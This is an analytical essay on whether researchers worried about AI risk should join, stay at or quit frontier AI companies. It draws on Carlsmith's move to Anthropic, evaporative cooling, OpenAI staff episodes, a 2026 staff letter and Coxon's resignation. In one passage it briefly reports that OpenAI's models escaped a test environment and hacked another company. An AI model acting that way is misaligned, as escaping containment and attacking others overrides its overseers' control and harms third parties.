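### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had studied the risks of AI, to help Anthropic design the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he estimated a double-digit percentage chance that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future. He thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in such a catastrophe, and that no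 private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

He accepted a version of the replacement excuse for companies. In his view, the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the danger of building it, so the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else may build it anyway. He added that people can use this argument very badly, for instance when they mainly want to be involved. About his own job, he made nearly the opposite argument, that his background made him especially well suited to the work.

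Carlsmith thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He noted that this comparison depends on what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If they would be at OpenAI, just as many people would be building powerful models. If half of them would be in universities or government, there would be fewer researchers in the industry and more among its critics.

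He wrote that whether Anthropic does net harm was not "a decisive crux" for him, provided that his own work there did good. A person's work can do good even at a company that does net harm. Suppose a company does 1,000 units of harm a year. A safety researcher prevents 20 units, but her presence also adds five by helping the company to recruit and sell. The world is 15 units better off with her there, though the company remains very harmful. If her presence added 30 units instead of five, the world would be ten units worse off. Her effect also depends on who would otherwise take the job. If the next candidate would have prevented 18 units and helped the company just as much, hiring her instead prevents only two more units of harm.

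Carlsmith qualified the claim in a footnote. He thought that, as a first approximation, a worker strengthens whatever her institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm. He added that the direction of her own work can outweigh this, but that she has to judge each case and allow for bias. The job might also be wrong in itself, even if its consequences are good. Carlsmith didn't try to settle that question, and relied instead on a fairly strong intuition that some of the safety-minded people he knows at AI companies are right to be there.

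That intuition won't persuade anyone who doubts it. It is also about people who are trying to make AI safer, so an engineer who makes models more powerful can't rely on it just because she works for the same company.

The same footnote mentions decision theories that tell people to consider how their choices correlate with other people's. A second footnote applies this to companies. If every company in the race reasoned alike, each should perhaps stop, since its stopping would be evidence that the others would too. Carlsmith replied that some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so their choices don't correlate with Anthropic's. That is a good reason to doubt that one company's restraint would end the race, but correlation could still matter for workers. If 500 worried researchers reason as Carlsmith does, his joining is evidence that many of them will join, and someone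 who accepts these theories should ask whether the world is better if they all do. Carlsmith partly recognised this problem, since he thought Anthropic might already employ too many of the people who worry about safety, but he decided to join anyway.

One reader called the post a full justification for not working at Anthropic and thought Carlsmith had overlooked an obvious alternative, working as a lobbyist or diplomat for a treaty to restrain the companies. Another answered that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. Outsiders can't settle this, because Carlsmith said much of his uncertainty was about what else he might do, and he chose not to explain his thinking about that.

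### Whether worried staff should stay

Some people who think AI is dangerous want worried researchers to stay at AI companies, even in jobs making AI more capable, because they fear that if the most worried staff leave, the remaining workforce will be less cautious. They call this evaporative cooling, after the way a hot liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape.

Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried, and 100 of them resign. The company fills 70 of the posts, and 7 of the new hires are worried. It now has 970 researchers, of whom 107 are worried. The worried share has fallen from 20 to 11 per cent, while the company has only 3 per cent fewer researchers. Whether the resignations did good depends on what the worried staff had been achieving at the company.

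Schneider and colleagues found that more honest students were less willing to take harmful jobs, and applicants to AI companies may well sort themselves in a similar way. There is much less evidence that worried employees restrain their employer. 80,000 Hours suggests that they can act as part of a company's conscience, but expects that complaints or resignations will often change nothing or backfire. OpenAI's board had far more formal power than any employee, yet it failed when it tried to remove the chief executive in 2023. People who favour staying answer that board members are a poor comparison, since they don't work alongside the staff every day.

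Coxon's description of Anthropic is a problem for those who favour staying. In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish translation, he said that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it well. But he thought Anthropic was racing too, because its staff believed that nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, a company can still race when its staff are worried. However, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is some evidence that a company with worried founders behaves differently and influences its rivals.

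Worried people can also become less worried while staying at a company. Expert 1 in the survey had noticed that people at capability companies tend to have or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that this was partly due to wishful thinking and conformity. Expert 4 could imagine someone joining to learn, befriending the researchers and coming to dismiss the danger without ever hearing a good argument for doing so. Pay makes leaving harder as well. Someone who stays so that the company has at least one worried employee may no longer be worried after five years.

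Meanwhile, she gives the company her labour and perhaps her reputation. Ellen argued that even safety research helps companies grow, because methods for controlling a model also make it easier to sell. 80,000 Hours accepts that this happens, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method makes models easier to control but has arguably sped up the whole field. The charity guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, though experts disagree about which research does.

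Ellen also accused the companies of "safety-washing", or using visible safety work to attract idealistic researchers and reassure politicians and customers. The reader who favoured joining replied that companies would still do this without the best safety researchers, only slightly less well. That may be true of an unknown researcher, but a person known for warning about AI is harder to replace in this role, because her joining suggests that a sceptic has looked at the company and approved. Carlsmith expected some people to read his move this way, and he wrote the post partly to make clear how far his approval went.

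The case for staying is therefore strongest for senior people who take part in decisions about safety. Expert 4 similarly would recommend taking a capability job to lobby from inside only to someone very senior. A junior capability engineer does work that others may only partly replace if she left, and her worries have little effect on the company's decisions.

### What earlier departures and threats changed

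In 2021 seven employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. They stayed in the field and created another frontier company, which has since hired thousands of people and competed hard with OpenAI. They also produced the safety policy that other companies seem to have imitated. Judging whether their leaving helped requires comparing the industry as it is with the industry without Anthropic, the same comparison that Carlsmith found difficult.

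Employees showed their power most clearly in November 2023, though they used it to bring back a chief executive rather than to refuse harmful work. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman, alleging that he had been dishonest. Most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, and within days Altman was back with a new board. The threat resembled a conditional pledge, and it worked because OpenAI could not have replaced so many people at once.

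The signers were not refusing harmful work, however. Altman appeared willing to take the staff to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, where they could have carried on with much the same research. The threat therefore put OpenAI at risk while the signers stood to lose little, and carrying it out would probably have moved capability work more than reduced it. Employees who wanted to stop the work could not count on a rival to hire them all, so their threat would be less believable, though carrying it out would do more to slow research. 80,000 Hours thought the episode cast doubt on whether OpenAI's leadership or structure would reliably put safety first.

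In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team resigned. They complained of too little support, reportedly because the company had not given them the fifth of its computing power it had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The resignations fit the fear of evaporative cooling, since the company lost safety researchers and kept developing its models. But the researchers left because they already lacked support, so staying might have achieved little.

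Speaking out had a clearer result that May. OpenAI had used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. After a public outcry, it ended the practice, which made it easier for people who left later to explain why. People who stay can also face limits. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval before publishing anything about his work there, but kept the right to publish his own views on other subjects, including AI.

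### The staff letter of July 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research might speed up AI progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing AI progress. One copy of the letter has 1,171 signatures and a later one has 1,224.

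The signers did not offer to stop working. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they didn't call for a pause either, only for the ability to slow down if necessary. Company leaders signed the letter too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording for letting people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. The request had to be modest to win such wide support. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

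The letter says that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, which is a version of the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. People use that excuse to justify carrying on, but the letter's signers treated the competition as a reason for a joint agreement.

There is about one signer for every 17 of the 20,900 researchers and engineers in Zeki's count, though some signers hold other kinds of job. If they had all stopped work instead, a labour exponent of 0.5 implies that research would have slowed by about 3 per cent, or ten or eleven days a year, assuming they were average researchers and nobody replaced them. The senior people on the list would probably make the slowdown larger, and replacement would make it smaller. A binding agreement between governments could slow research far more, but the signers asked only for the tools to make one possible.

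Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing development. Altman also said in an interview that it might be necessary. But he linked his remarks to an incident OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The letter may have helped by showing researchers how many of their colleagues shared their concern, which is what John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another AI company, valued in it. There is no good evidence that the letter changed what the companies were doing.

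### Coxon's resignation and what followed

Coxon worked for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so he was giving up the most direct kind of capability work. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left before he was entitled to any of its shares. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

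He also challenged the argument that the work would happen anyway, asking researchers at AI companies whether they should therefore keep their heads down or use the moment to demand something better. He urged them to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, and they could do that without resigning.

There is no public sign that Coxon's resignation delayed any model, but it had a much larger effect on public debate. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Hubinger's reply shows that an employee can give an equally stark warning and keep his job. But Hubinger was responding to Coxon, and he might not have made that statement, or drawn much notice with it, if nobody had resigned.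 Because Coxon gave up his shares, his warning was also harder to dismiss as advertising for Anthropic's products.

The effects on policy are harder to establish. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but he had already been calling for regulation. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate to support the same legislation. That is the newspaper's interpretation, and the senators had other reasons to act that summer, including the hacking incidents. News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026) reports that Amodei also called for a slower pace, with support from Altman and Elon Musk.

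Coxon's influence is easier to trace in New York, where City Council speaker Julie Menin invited him to testify on 5 October. Cattan and Nahmias (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify at NYC hearing on AI*, reported that the council also expected to hear from Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The council was considering bills that would let people sue AI developers for some harms and require outside checks on some systems. Another proposal would give whistleblowers part of any fine resulting from their reports, but would offer nothing to someone who quietly turned down a job.

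Investors still backed Anthropic, which ended its first day on the stock market in November with a value of $1.3 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). That day Coxon spoke outside its headquarters, where protesters were demanding a ban on AI that builds its own successors. He still owned OpenAI shares, which he had called "blood money", and after public ridicule he promised to give their whole value to AI safety organisations. He planned to work for a non-profit. He said he would ideally do safety research, but he thought there was too little time for it and that only political action would slow the companies down. If he is right, a researcher who leaves without telling anyone why does almost nothing to slow them.
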